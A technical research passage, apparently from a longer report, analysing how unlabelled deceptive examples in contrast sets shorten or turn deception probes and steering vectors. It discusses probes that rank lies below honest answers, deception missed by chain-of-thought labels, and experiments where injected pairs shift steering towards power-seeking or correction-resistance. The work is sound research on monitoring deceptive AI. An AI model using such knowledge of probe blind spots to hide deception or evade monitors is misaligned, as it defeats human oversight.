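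Contamination under SCAR multiplies both ends of this range by 1/(1 − π). Researchers who tune α separately for each vector will hardly notice, but those who compare several vectors at the same α may conclude that one concept is harder to steer when its contrast set was only more contaminated.

Shortening also makes the direction less reliable when data are limited. The algebra above uses exact averages, but averages from a finite sample contain random error, which does not shrink with the vector. Keeping the typical angular error the same requires about 1/(1 − π)² times as many examples as a clean set would, or about twice as many at π = 30%.

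### When hidden positives score below true negatives

Under strong selection bias, a probe can rank hidden positives below honest answers. To see when this happens, measure all activations from the average true negative, so that μN = 0. The observed vector becomes d = μP − πμH, and the average score of the hidden positives along it is

d · μH = μP · μH − π‖μH‖²

True negatives score 0 on average. The hidden positives therefore score lower than true negatives when

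π > μP · μH / ‖μH‖²

Subtracting πμH shifts the vector away from the hidden positives, and the shift grows with their number. If the hidden positives have little in common with the labelled ones, even a small shift is enough to turn the vector.

Suppose activations have three coordinates, one for what all deception shares, one for a feature of the labelled kind and one for a feature of the hidden kind. If μP = (1, 3, 0) and μH = (1, 0, 3), then μP · μH is 1 and ‖μH‖² is 10, so the limit is 10%. At a contamination rate of 20%, the observed vector is (0.8, 3, −0.6). Hidden positives score −1 on average and labelled positives score 9.8, so the probe would look excellent on any test that used only labelled positives and honest answers. Subtracting this vector to suppress deception would lower the first two coordinates but raise the third, moving activations towards the feature of the hidden kind.

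This is a constructed case with numbers chosen to make the limit low. In the two-coordinate example, μP · μH and ‖μH‖² are both 4, so the limit is 100% and the hidden positives never fall below the true negatives.

The limit equals the cosine of the angle between μP and μH times the ratio of their lengths, a form that is easier to compare with published results. The cosine is 1 when the vectors have the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the vectors are equally long, the limit is the cosine. If the cosine is negative, the hidden kind scores below true negatives even when the contrast set is clean.

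### Probes trained on contaminated data

Trained probes also take account of how activations vary within each set. The simplest to analyse is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classical method whose weights are

w = S⁻¹(average of the positives − average of the contrast set)

S is the covariance matrix, which measures how much each coordinate of an activation varies within the sets and how the coordinates vary together. LDA is the best possible classifier when the activations in each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and both classes have the same covariance matrix, Σ. On clean data, LDA's weights are Σ⁻¹δ, where δ = μP − μN.

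Contamination under SCAR changes both parts of the formula. The difference of averages shrinks to (1 − π)δ, as before. The contrast set also becomes more spread out, because it now has one cluster of true negatives and another of hidden positives. All the extra spread is along δ, so the covariance matrix becomes Σ + kδδᵀ, where k is π(1 − π) times the contrast set's share of the training data. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after an addition of this kind. Applied to δ, it yields

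(Σ + kδδᵀ)⁻¹δ = Σ⁻¹δ / (1 + kΔ²), where Δ² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

Since 1 + kΔ² is just a number, the weights get shorter but keep their direction.

Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, proved a similar result for labels that flip at random, at the same rate in both classes. The same steps of the proof work for the one-sided errors in Tanaka and colleagues' description of unlabelled data as noisy negatives. Cannings and colleagues found that the boundary between the predicted classes stays parallel to the best one but is usually in the wrong place when the classes differ in size. In their simulation, with 90% of the data in one class and 30% of the labels wrong, LDA's error rate stayed above the best possible rate of 7.0% even with very large training sets.

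One-sided contamination moves the boundary even when the two sets are equally large. With equal sets, LDA puts the boundary halfway between the two averages. Hidden positives shift the contrast set's average towards the positives, and the boundary moves with it, so the probe misses more positives. If the classes are two standard deviations apart and π is 30%, the probe misses 24% of positives instead of 16%, while the false alarm rate falls from 16% to 10% and the AUROC does not change.

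Logistic regression has no formula for its weights, but a symmetry argument shows that it gives the same direction. If there is no penalty on large weights, we can rescale the activations so that each class forms a round cloud without changing which classifier is best. Under SCAR, the centres of all the clouds lie on one line. Flipping the sign of every coordinate perpendicular to this line doesn't change the distribution of the data, so any weight vector fits exactly as well as its mirror image.

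Logistic regression minimises a convex function, so the point halfway between two equally good solutions is at least as good as either. A weight vector and its mirror image are equally good, and the point halfway between them lies on the line. The best weights therefore lie along the line, and undoing the rescaling turns them into a multiple of Σ⁻¹δ, the direction that LDA finds.

Teisseyre, Mielniczuk and Łazęcka prove a more general version of this result in *Different strategies of fitting logistic regression for positive and unlabelled data*. Under SCAR, treating unlabelled examples as negatives preserves the direction if the average of the features changes linearly with position along the true direction. Gaussian data meet this condition, and so do some distributions with heavier tails.

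Teisseyre and colleagues also explain why the weights shrink. If reviewers label a fraction c of all positives, even an unmistakable positive has only a probability c of being labelled, so the fitted curve has to be flatter than the true one. When the pooled features follow a normal distribution centred on zero and the true probabilities follow a logistic curve, the weights keep at most a fraction c of their length.

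### What breaks these results

Selection bias turns trained probes too. For LDA with Gaussian classes of equal covariance, the condition for reversed scores has the same form as before, except that Σ⁻¹ weights the products:

π > μPᵀΣ⁻¹μH / μHᵀΣ⁻¹μH

The extra spread in the contrast set shrinks the hidden positives' average score but can't change its sign. In the three-coordinate example, the limit is again 10% if all coordinates vary equally and independently, and may be higher or lower otherwise.

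When the two classes have different spreads, contamination can turn LDA's direction even under SCAR. Suppose the clean difference of means is (1, 1), the positives have variances of 1 and 4 along the two coordinates, and the negatives have variances of 4 and 1. With clean sets of equal size, the average variance is the same along both coordinates, so LDA's weights are at 45° to the first axis. At π = 30%, the positives contribute more to the average than the negatives, and the angle falls to about 35°. The difference of means stays at 45°, which is an argument for using it when the classes have different spreads.

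Most probe training includes a penalty on large weights, which also weakens the guarantee for logistic regression. A strong penalty pulls the weights away from Σ⁻¹δ and towards δ. Contamination changes the penalty's strength relative to the data, so it can turn the weights when activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

The most common problem in practice is probably a shortage of data. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, trained one of their probes on 550 examples, each an activation with 8,192 coordinates. With more coordinates than examples, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, including wrong ones. Its direction then depends on which examples are mislabelled, and we can infer little about it from results for large samples.

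### Do different kinds of deception have different directions?

Selection bias turns a direction only if the model's activations differ between the hidden positives and the labelled ones. If all deception produced similar activations, the direction would hardly depend on which kinds the reviewers caught.

Some evidence supports this hopeful view. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on lies from one model family and tested them on lies from another, told in a different format. The two formats were role-play and a bluffing game, and the mean AUROC was 0.821. A probe trained only on English lies also detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.000. The result across formats is more relevant here, because translating a lie doesn't change what kind of lie it is, but an AUROC of 0.821 is still compatible with substantial differences.

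Natarajan and colleagues generated a test set for each of their 16 types of deception and ran every probe on every set. The probe trained on the matching type ranked among the best three in 8 of the 16 cases. Random rankings would put it there in about three cases, so the types leave partly distinct traces. But in the other eight cases, at least three probes trained on something else did better, which suggests a lot of overlap. Counterfeiting stood out because it had its own direction and its matched probe greatly outperformed the general one.

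Luikham reports numbers that can be used in the formulas above. Luikham compared instructed deception, where the prompt tells the model to deceive, with spontaneous deception, where the scenario only gives it a reason to. In both settings the model either fabricated something or left something out. A language model judged which of the spontaneous answers were deceptive. Luikham then computed a difference of means in each setting from the activations on the model's answers.

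The instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 expected for unrelated directions. They are therefore related, but still about 60° apart.

A researcher might label instructed deception as positive and draw the contrast set from ordinary answers, some of which are spontaneously deceptive. If the two kinds of deception are equally far from honest answers, 10% contamination would turn the vector by about 5°, and 30% would turn it by about 17°. Hidden fabrications would score below honest answers only if they made up more than 52% of the contrast set, and hidden omissions only if they made up more than 44%.

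These figures are rough because they assume equal lengths, though Luikham does not report the lengths, and a single set of honest answers, though the study used separate ones. Still, they suggest that modest contamination does less damage than training on the wrong kind of positive, which turns the direction by about 60° even without contamination. If so, better coverage of the positives would help more than cleaner negatives.

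Poor coverage hurt Luikham's probes. A classifier trained on instructed deception to sort answers into fabrication, omission and honesty recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Probes that only separated deceptive answers from honest ones did better. The best one trained on instructed deception had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 0.893 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.934 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. Training on spontaneous deception and testing on instructed deception gave 0.980. Luikham studied a single model, with scenarios written by another model.

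In the same study, two directions that hardly overlapped had similar effects on behaviour, which is a reason not to infer too much from cosines. On the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins, the instructed and spontaneous directions had cosines of only 0.052 and 0.008. Yet directions taken from that token steered well across settings. Subtracting the instructed direction reduced the judge's average omission score on spontaneous prompts from 49.7 to 17.4 out of 100, and subtracting the spontaneous direction reduced it to 14.0.

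### Lies about knowledge

Reversed scores occur even without contamination. Al Zami and colleagues tested detectors on a version of Harm Pressure in which a model says whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question. In most of the lies, the model denies knowing an answer it has been shown to know. At layer 20 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions had an AUROC of 0.109 on this dataset, which means it ranked an honest answer above a lie about 89% of the time. A second direction, the average activation in deceptive roles minus the average in honest roles, had an AUROC of 0.148.

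Both directions came from data whose negatives were meant to be honest, so hidden positives are probably not the cause. The limit in the condition above would be below zero, because these lies already fall on the wrong side of honest answers. The problem also depended on the layer. At layer 40, the instruction probe scored 0.936 and the role-play direction 0.593.

The wording of the answers explains much of this. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies included a claim not to know the answer, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Checking replies for that claim gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. At layer 40, some random directions scored as high as 0.926. Scores far below 0.5 must be about as common as scores far above it, because a random direction and its opposite are equally likely. An extreme score on this dataset, high or low, is therefore weak evidence about deception.

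To add the missing kind of lie to the positives, the researchers wrote four roles that falsely deny knowledge, along with six honest counterparts. With these included, the role-play direction's score at layer 20 rose from 0.148 to 0.882. The score was no longer reversed, but the improvement depended on the wording of the denials rather than on whether they were false. At layer 40, a direction built from the new roles alone flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials.

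To remove the effect of wording, the researchers compared only the 78 lies and 112 honest replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." The three main role-play directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721 at layer 40, within the range of random directions, which reached 0.733.

A direction for knowledge did better, scoring 0.793 on the identical replies. To find it, the researchers took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, wrote the same denial after each, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. This direction also beat random directions clearly on Mistral's model and narrowly on Qwen's, but not on Gemma, where only 34 lies were available.

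The knowledge direction may not measure knowledge alone, because the lies and the honest denials were answers to different questions. An ordinary supervised probe also did about as well on Llama, at 0.779. But the dataset seems to contain more than one useful direction. A probe trained on it did better at all 16 layers tested when combined with the direction from the new roles, with AUROC rising from 0.949 to 0.978 at layer 40.

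The instruction probe that scored 0.936 at layer 40 ranked answers well, but it caught none of the 139 lies when the researchers set its threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. Contamination is not known to have caused this failure either, but a shifted threshold can make a probe with the right direction fail in the same way.

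## How much corruption do steering vectors and probes withstand in experiments?

In theory, hidden positives that resemble the labelled ones only shorten the difference-of-means vector, while hidden positives of a different kind can also change its direction. Experiments can show how much of either kind a dataset can contain before the steering vector stops working. The most direct evidence comes from *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, in which researchers deliberately corrupted datasets that produce good steering vectors.

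The researchers steered three open-weight models (Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B) towards six behaviours from Anthropic's evaluation datasets: coordinating with other AIs, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, trying to survive and resisting correction. Each dataset had 1,000 pairs, each with the same multiple-choice question answered once in a way that shows the behaviour and once in a way that doesn't. The steering vector was the difference of means over 800 pairs. On the other 200 questions, the researchers measured how far the model's score for the answer showing the behaviour exceeded its score for the alternative.

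They tuned the steering strength α on the clean vector and used the same α after corrupting the data. Corruption that shortened the vector therefore weakened the steering, even if the vector's direction was still right.

### Random text, swapped labels and a second behaviour

Steering mostly still worked when the researchers corrupted up to 10–20% of the contrast pairs. Above that, the damage depended on the type of corruption.

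Random text did the least harm. When the researchers replaced some pairs with strings of random characters of the same length, the vector became shorter but its direction hardly changed. Steering usually suffered little, even when 40% of the pairs were random.

Swapping the positive and negative labels had a larger effect. For most behaviours, steering became clearly weaker once more than 20% of the pairs were swapped. The vector's direction again stayed almost the same, but it lost much more of its length. The researchers note that retuning the steering strength would offset almost all of the effect of this kind of corruption.

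The worst results came from coordinated corruption, in which pairs for a second behaviour replace some of the original ones. This turned the vector towards the second behaviour, most clearly when the two behaviours had largely opposite vectors, as coordinating with other AIs and resisting correction did in Llama (cosine −0.67). The corrupted vector induced the intended behaviour less strongly and began to induce the second one. In a few cases on Mistral and OLMo, the intended behaviour weakened without the second one becoming stronger.

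The changes were smaller and less consistent when the two behaviours had similar vectors, such as when power-seeking pairs were mixed into the data for steering towards coordination (cosine 0.80). Sometimes the injected data improved steering, perhaps because a wider range of related examples gave a more general vector, but it still strengthened the injected behaviour.

A user might not notice this side effect, because the intended behaviour still works under moderate corruption. Scores on a 100-question general knowledge test hardly changed either. Using 8,068 pairs instead of 800 reduced the variation between runs but left the average damage about the same.

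### What this implies for contaminated contrast sets

None of these experiments contaminated only the contrast set, but algebra can relate them to that case. If a fraction ε of the pairs is swapped, the examples labeled positive average (1 − ε)μP + εμN and those labeled negative average (1 − ε)μN + εμP. Their difference is (1 − 2ε)(μP − μN). Each swap distorts both averages, whereas contamination distorts only the contrast set's average.

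The table gives the expected difference of means for each kind of fault. Here v is the clean vector μP − μN, and u is the steering vector of the injected behaviour.

| Fault in the data | Difference of means |
|---|---|
| Fraction ε of pairs replaced with random text | (1 − ε)v |
| Fraction ε of pairs swapped | (1 − 2ε)v |
| Fraction ε of pairs replaced with pairs for another behaviour | (1 − ε)v + εu |
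| Contrast set contaminated at rate π, under SCAR | (1 − π)v |
| Contrast set contaminated at rate π, with selection bias | (1 − π)v + π(μP − μH) |

Swapping 20% of the pairs or replacing 40% of them with random text leaves 60% of the vector's length. This fits the experiments, where neither did much harm. Contamination of 40% under SCAR would shorten the vector by the same amount, so it should do about as little harm to steering.

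Selection bias is closer to coordinated corruption, because both mix a second vector into the steering vector. How far the steering vector turns depends on the angle between the two. For vectors of equal length with a cosine of −0.67, replacing 20% of the pairs turns the steering vector by about 13°, and replacing 40% turns it by about 42°. With a cosine of 0.80, replacing 40% turns it by only about 15°.

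Selection bias mixes the vector μP − μH into the clean vector. The cosine between the two is negative only if the hidden positives lie further along the clean vector than the labelled ones, which seems unlikely when reviewers miss the subtler cases. Luikham's fabrication results imply a cosine of about 0.49 if instructed and spontaneous deception are equally far from honest answers. The experiments with similar behaviours are therefore a better guide to selection bias than those with opposite behaviours.

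The steering researchers also tested rotation alone, by adding artificial activations that rotated the vector by a chosen angle. Steering weakened as the angle grew, with large differences between trials, but it generally still worked after moderate rotations. They conclude that a cone of directions can steer effectively. Steering would probably tolerate the rotation of about 17° estimated earlier for 30% contamination with Luikham's fabrications, though the vector might also affect behaviours that nobody measured.

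### Can a more robust average undo the damage?

A difference of means is only as good as its two averages, so the researchers tried replacing the ordinary average with estimators designed to resist bad data. The one that worked best comes from Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*. It has three steps:

1. Make a rough estimate of the average from part of the data. To do this, split that part into groups, average each group, and take the median of the group averages separately for each coordinate.
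2. Measure how far the examples lie from the rough estimate, and discard the farthest ones.
3. Average the rest.

In the original version, the discarded examples and those used in the first step still count in the final average, but as if they lay exactly at the rough estimate.

Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, set the number of examples to discard equal to the number they expected to be corrupted. Overestimating this number can reduce accuracy. On clean data, a simplified version of the estimator became much less accurate when they set the expected amount of corruption higher.

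The case for using Lee and Valiant's estimator on steering data is purely experimental. Their mathematical guarantee applies to uncorrupted data with occasional extreme values, and even at its loosest settings it requires roughly 28 billion examples, though they did not try to optimise the constants.

The estimator handles some kinds of corruption fairly well. With up to 30% random text, it did as well as an average over only the clean pairs. It did nearly as well as that average when fewer than 40% of the pairs had swapped labels, mainly because it restored the vector's length. It also removed much of the effect of injecting an opposite behaviour.

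The robust estimator was less dependable when the injected behaviour was similar to the intended one. It usually reduced the injected behaviour but often weakened the intended one slightly further. When the researchers mixed power-seeking pairs into the wealth-seeking data, the robust vector was closer to power-seeking than the ordinary difference of means was, because the estimator had discarded wealth-seeking examples as outliers and kept the injected ones. Selection bias also tends to mix in a vector correlated with the clean one, so this failure is a reason not to rely on the method for contaminated contrast sets.

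Most of the other robust estimators gave almost the same vector as the ordinary average. One of them, quantum entropy scoring, looks for directions in which the data vary more than clean data should and removes the examples that contribute most to the extra variation. It often found no outliers in the steering data.

This was surprising because quantum entropy scoring had done best in Anderson and Phillips' tests on artificial data. In one test they used 500 examples with 500 coordinates each and corrupted 10% of the examples. The ordinary average missed the true mean by a distance of 2.47. The original version of quantum entropy scoring missed it by 20.81 because its threshold assumes far more examples than coordinates. Correcting the threshold reduced the error to 1.04, about what the clean examples alone would give. Lee and Valiant's method did poorly on similar data, and the methods ranked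 in nearly the opposite order on real activations.

The steering researchers suggest two reasons: real activations do not follow a Gaussian distribution, and there were more coordinates than examples. They also tried subtracting the activations within each pair before taking a robust average, but this generally removed less of the corruption.

### Why hidden positives need not be outliers

A hidden positive can differ clearly from true negatives along the concept direction and still be about as far from their average as a typical true negative is, because distance adds up the variation in all of the activation's thousands of coordinates.

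Suppose the true negatives vary independently by one standard deviation in each of 4,096 coordinates, the number in the two 7B models. Almost all of them then lie between 62 and 66 standard deviations from their average. Lee and Valiant describe high-dimensional Gaussian data in general as looking like a spherical shell. Anyone who knew the concept direction could easily pick out a hidden positive shifted five standard deviations along it. But the positive's typical distance from the average is √(4,096 + 25), or about 64.2, compared with 64 for a true negative.

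A distance-based filter helps little when the difference is 0.2. If contaminated examples make up 20% of the contrast set, discarding the farthest 20% lowers the contamination rate only to about 18%. Most of the discarded examples are slightly unusual true negatives.

Filters that check for excess variance are more likely to detect these same hidden positives, but they need enough data. The hidden positives raise the variance along the concept direction from 1 to 5. With only 800 examples, the largest apparent variance in clean data is between 10 and 11 by chance alone, and the threshold that Anderson and Phillips recommend is about 13. The contaminated direction would have an apparent variance of about 11, so the filter would not flag it.

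With 8,068 examples, the threshold drops to about 3.3, below the apparent variance of about 5.6, so the filter should work. But robust estimators removed only part of the damage in the steering experiments with the larger datasets, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation. The irregular shape of real activations probably matters too. For example, if differences in text length or topic cause most of the variation to lie along a few directions, the most distant examples may be unusual texts rather than corrupted ones.

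The success despite swapped labels suggests that the difference between right and wrong answers in those multiple-choice datasets was large relative to other variation. Subtle deception among ordinary answers may stand out less.

### Probes trained on wrong labels

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of probes. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a text message is spam. Each training set had up to 1,024 examples. They flipped randomly chosen labels, from none to half of them in eleven steps, and tested the probes on examples with unflipped labels.

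The researchers tested whether a sparse autoencoder would make probes more resistant to wrong labels. A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes an activation using thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. A probe limited to a small number of them should be less able to fit random errors. The researchers trained a probe on the 128 features that differed most between the two classes and compared it with ordinary logistic regression on the full activation.

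The autoencoder probes did no better on average at any level of noise. Kantamneni and colleagues plot the scores but don't state the average loss at each level, so the study is stronger evidence about which method to use than about how much noise is acceptable.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes earlier results from some of the same researchers, in which autoencoder probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but only when the researchers picked the best method after seeing the test results. When they used validation data instead, they could not reliably identify the best method. However, Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, reports that its autoencoder probes outperformed other approaches under label noise in one application, detecting personal data. Both findings could be right, since an average over 113 tasks can hide individual tasks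 where autoencoder probes are better.

Flipping labels at random in two equally large classes has the same effect on a difference of means as swapping pairs. Flipping 20% of the labels leaves the vector at 60% of its length, and flipping 50% leaves nothing. The vector's length doesn't affect AUROC, so any drop in AUROC under random flips comes from limited data. Gemma's activations have 3,584 coordinates, several times the number of training examples.

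### Does it help to add more negatives?

Random negatives introduce a different problem, because each draw gives a slightly different direction. Wenkmann and Garreau measured this for concept activation vectors by computing 50 vectors from separate random draws at each sample size, from 10 to 300 negatives. The variance fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of negatives for images, tables, text, and combinations of images and text. Of the methods they compared on tabular data, the difference of means gave the most stable vectors for a given computing time.

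Contamination can cause part of this variation. If 4% of a pool is hidden positives, a random sample of 50 has about a 13% chance of containing none and a 5% chance of containing five or more. So if two researchers sample from the same pool, one could get a clean contrast set and the other a set with π = 10%.

Larger samples remove such differences, but the vectors then converge on the direction they would have if computed from the whole pool, including its hidden positives. Agreement between repeated draws therefore shows that the sample was large enough, but not that the pool was clean.

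Quantities computed from a vector can stay unstable even when the vector has stabilized. One common metric is the fraction of a class's examples for which moving along the concept direction would raise the model's output for that class. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of this fraction often stopped falling as they added negative examples, because some of the class's examples are almost unaffected by the concept and a tiny change in the vector can change whether they are counted. They recommend averaging the fraction over several draws of negative examples.

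Extra negative examples are most useful when positive examples are scarce, as they usually are for rare misbehaviour. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) compared balanced training sets with sets that had the same few positives and many more negatives. With only 1–10 positives, the larger sets gave better probes on average for spam and honesty detection.

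*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports that, among the best probes with 1–10 positives, using many negatives raised AUROC by 0.045 on a collection of emails and by 0.055 on MASK. With 50–150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. When probes classified a different kind of spam, text messages, the extra negatives reduced the share of spam they caught by 0.031 with few positives and by 0.059 with more.

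Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional positive examples. This helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many generated ones made the probes worse.

Adding negatives from a real log would also add hidden positives, but this may be a reasonable trade-off if the behaviour is rare. Suppose a researcher has five labelled examples of misbehaviour and 5,000 ordinary transcripts, five of which contain the same misbehaviour. These five hidden positives make up only 0.1% of the contrast set, so they barely affect its average, though a probe flexible enough to fit individual examples could still learn to score them as harmless.

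### Errors that are not random

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers started with data they treated as clean and corrupted randomly chosen examples. Real labelling errors, however, tend to depend on the example.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* examines naturally occurring label errors in CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. When Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, the majority disagreed with 25% of the original labels. A logistic regression probe trained on the original labels agreed with the majority votes about as often as the original labels did. If the errors had been random, a good probe could have averaged them out and been more accurate than its training labels. The probe may have learned some of the errors, or grammaticality may be hard to read from a single activation.

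A systematic skew in the training examples can badly weaken a steering vector even when every label is correct. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), researchers built steering vectors for ten concepts by subtracting an overall mean, using training sets of equal size with either a natural mix of topics or about 90% of the examples from one group of topics. The steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed data, where the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the direction of the dominant topic. Removing the part of the vector along that direction raised the score to 0.583.

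This is confounding rather than contamination, but hidden positives selected by topic or style could change a vector's direction in a similar way. To measure that, researchers would need a dataset with several kinds of deception already labelled. They could train a probe on one kind, hide another in the contrast set at known rates, and test how well the probe detects the hidden kind. Randomly swapping labels can't substitute for this, because the swapped examples come from the same distribution as the correctly labelled ones.

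## Can the share of hidden positives in a contrast set be estimated?

Researchers know how much of a dataset they corrupted on purpose, but in a real contrast set they have to estimate π, the share of hidden positives. They can estimate it from the activations or by checking a sample of the examples. The two methods fail for different reasons, so it helps to use both.

### Why the data alone cannot determine π

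Even if SCAR holds and a researcher knows exactly how activations are distributed among the labelled positives and in the contrast set, that isn't enough to determine π. If hidden positives make up 10% of the contrast set, the same data also fit a π of 4%, provided that one in sixteen negatives has an activation that looks just like a positive's. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) gives the general rule that if one value of π fits the data, so does every smaller one, down to zero.

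This matters for deception because of cases like the secret-service scenario. If a model has the same activations when it writes fiction about a liar as when it lies, no analysis of those activations can determine how many of the examples are lies.

The usual solution, proposed in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010), is to assume that the distribution of true negatives is not itself a mixture containing the distribution of positives. Later papers call this condition irreducibility. When it holds, π is the largest share of positives that fits the data.

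Irreducibility holds if some region of activation space contains only positives. Sanderson and Scott (2013), in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection*, consider this a reasonable assumption for many real problems. They give the example of handwritten digits, some of which are too clear to be mistaken for any other digit. For deception, it would be enough if a few outright lies produced activations that no honest answer produces.

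The condition can hold without such a region. Sanderson and Scott note that two bell-shaped distributions with different averages also meet it if the positives vary at least as much as the negatives. These distributions overlap everywhere, but negatives become vanishingly rare relative to positives far enough out.

The condition can fail when the positives vary less than the negatives, as might happen with a narrow type of misbehaviour among varied ordinary text. Suppose positives average 2 on some score with a standard deviation of 1, while negatives average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. At every score, the negatives' density is at least 26% of the positives' density. If the true π is 10%, the largest share that fits these scores is 33%.

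Even with irreducibility, a finite sample guarantees little. Blanchard and colleagues proved that data can put an upper limit on π without further assumptions about the distributions, but not a useful lower limit. (The limits are reversed in their paper, because their π is the share of examples outside the known class.) True negatives may be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from positives, so under SCAR we can show from the data that contamination is low but can't prove that there is any. For the same reason, however large the sample, every estimator's worst-case average error stays above some positive constant. *A Rate of Convergence for Mixture Proportion Estimation* (Scott, 2015) shows how fast an estimate approaches the true value under a stronger assumption about the distributions.

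Newer methods rely on other assumptions. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, give a more general condition and show how to adapt existing estimators to it by resampling the data. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) instead assumes that two features are independent within a class. That seems doubtful for two coordinates of the same activation, since both depend on the same text.

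### Estimating π from a classifier's scores

A practical method is best bin estimation, which Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, introduced. It works with any classifier that produces scores, including a linear probe:

1. Split the labelled positives and the contrast set into training and held-out parts.
2. Train a classifier on the training parts to separate labelled positives from contrast examples.
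3. Score the held-out examples. For each possible cutoff, find the share of labelled positives and the share of contrast examples that score above it.
4. Divide the contrast set's pass rate by the labelled positives' pass rate. Choose the cutoff where this ratio plus a margin for sampling error is lowest, and report the ratio there as the estimate of π.

Under SCAR, hidden positives pass any cutoff as often as labelled ones, so

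contrast pass rate / positive pass rate = π + (1 − π) × (negative pass rate / positive pass rate)

The last term is never negative, so apart from sampling error, the ratio is at least π at every cutoff. It equals π when no true negatives pass. If 40% of labelled positives and 4% of contrast examples pass, π is at most 4/40, or 10%. A poor classifier lets more negatives through, so its estimate is too high, but it is still an upper bound.

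In the earlier example, reviewers recognised 60 deceptive answers out of 1,000 and missed 40. Holding out half of the data leaves 30 labelled positives and 470 contrast examples, about 20 of which are hidden positives. Suppose 12 labelled positives, 8 hidden positives and 11 honest answers pass a cutoff. The ratio is then about 10%, although the true π is 4.3%. A stricter cutoff passed by 6 labelled positives, 4 hidden positives and no honest answers would give the correct 4.3%. But with so few examples, the estimate would change to 5.3% if one more hidden positive passed, or 3.2% if one fewer did. This is why the method adds a margin when it chooses the cutoff.

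The upper bound is uncertain. For a cutoff fixed in advance, the 10% in this example has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 19%. Garg and colleagues prove a more cautious bound that holds for all cutoffs at once, but here it guarantees only that the true ratio is below 83%. With ten times as many examples and the same pass rates, that limit falls to about 20%. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) proves that, under SCAR, its estimate of π follows a normal distribution in large samples, which is the usual basis for a confidence interval.

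Garg and colleagues tested best bin estimation on images and film reviews, with a true π of 50%. The average error ranged from 1 percentage point for film reviews to 18 for one image classifier. But they used the true labels to choose when to stop training each classifier, and a researcher with a contaminated contrast set wouldn't have those labels. Training for longer made the estimates worse, because large networks memorise the hidden positives as negatives. A method that alternates between estimating π and retraining the classifier avoided this and usually had smaller errors. Even an error of 1 point would be large if a contrast set's π were 4%.

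Best bin estimation is still used, for example in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) to train a model to write X-ray reports. However, no one appears to have published an estimate of π for a contrast set of language model activations. The closest work may be HaloScope, a hallucination detection method described in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025). It treats unlabelled model answers as a mixture of truthful and hallucinated ones with rate π, then estimates which are which to train a classifier.

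### How selection bias breaks the upper bound

The upper bound depends on hidden positives passing the cutoff as often as labelled ones. Suppose the true π is 20%, and 40% of labelled positives pass the cutoff, but only 5% of hidden positives and no negatives do. Then 1% of the contrast set passes, and the estimated upper bound is 1/40, or 2.5%, which is an eighth of the true value. More data would only narrow the confidence interval around 2.5%.

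A classifier trained on chain-of-thought labels may learn to recognise explicit language about deceiving. Unverbalised deception would then never pass a high cutoff, and the estimate would be close to zero whatever the true π.

The same can happen when the two sets come from different sources. Suppose the labelled positives are role-played lies and the contrast set is a chat log. The classifier can separate them by format alone, so it gives hardly anything in the chat log a high score, even the lies. A score-based estimate is therefore most credible when the labelled positives come from the same pool as the contrast set, and even then only if some kinds of positive were not much more likely to be labelled than others.

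Testing for selection bias is difficult without already knowing π. The test in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* treats the highest-scoring unlabelled examples as the hidden positives, using π to decide how many. It then checks whether the labelled positives look like a random sample of all the positives.

The test detected several kinds of selection bias in experiments. But a researcher who entered the estimate of 2.5% would compare the labelled positives only with the contrast examples that most resemble them, and leave out most of the hidden positives. According to the paper, estimating π under selection bias requires further assumptions.

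### Auditing a random sample

A researcher can instead estimate the share by checking every example in a random sample of the contrast set, provided the auditor can recognise hidden positives. This requires neither SCAR nor irreducibility, because each kind of hidden positive has the same expected share in the sample as in the contrast set.

If the auditor is perfect and finds no positives among n examples, the 95% upper limit on π is about 3/n (the rule of three). Finding no positives in 300 examples gives a limit of about 1%. If the auditor finds 12 in 300, the estimate is 4%, with a confidence interval of about 2% to 7%.

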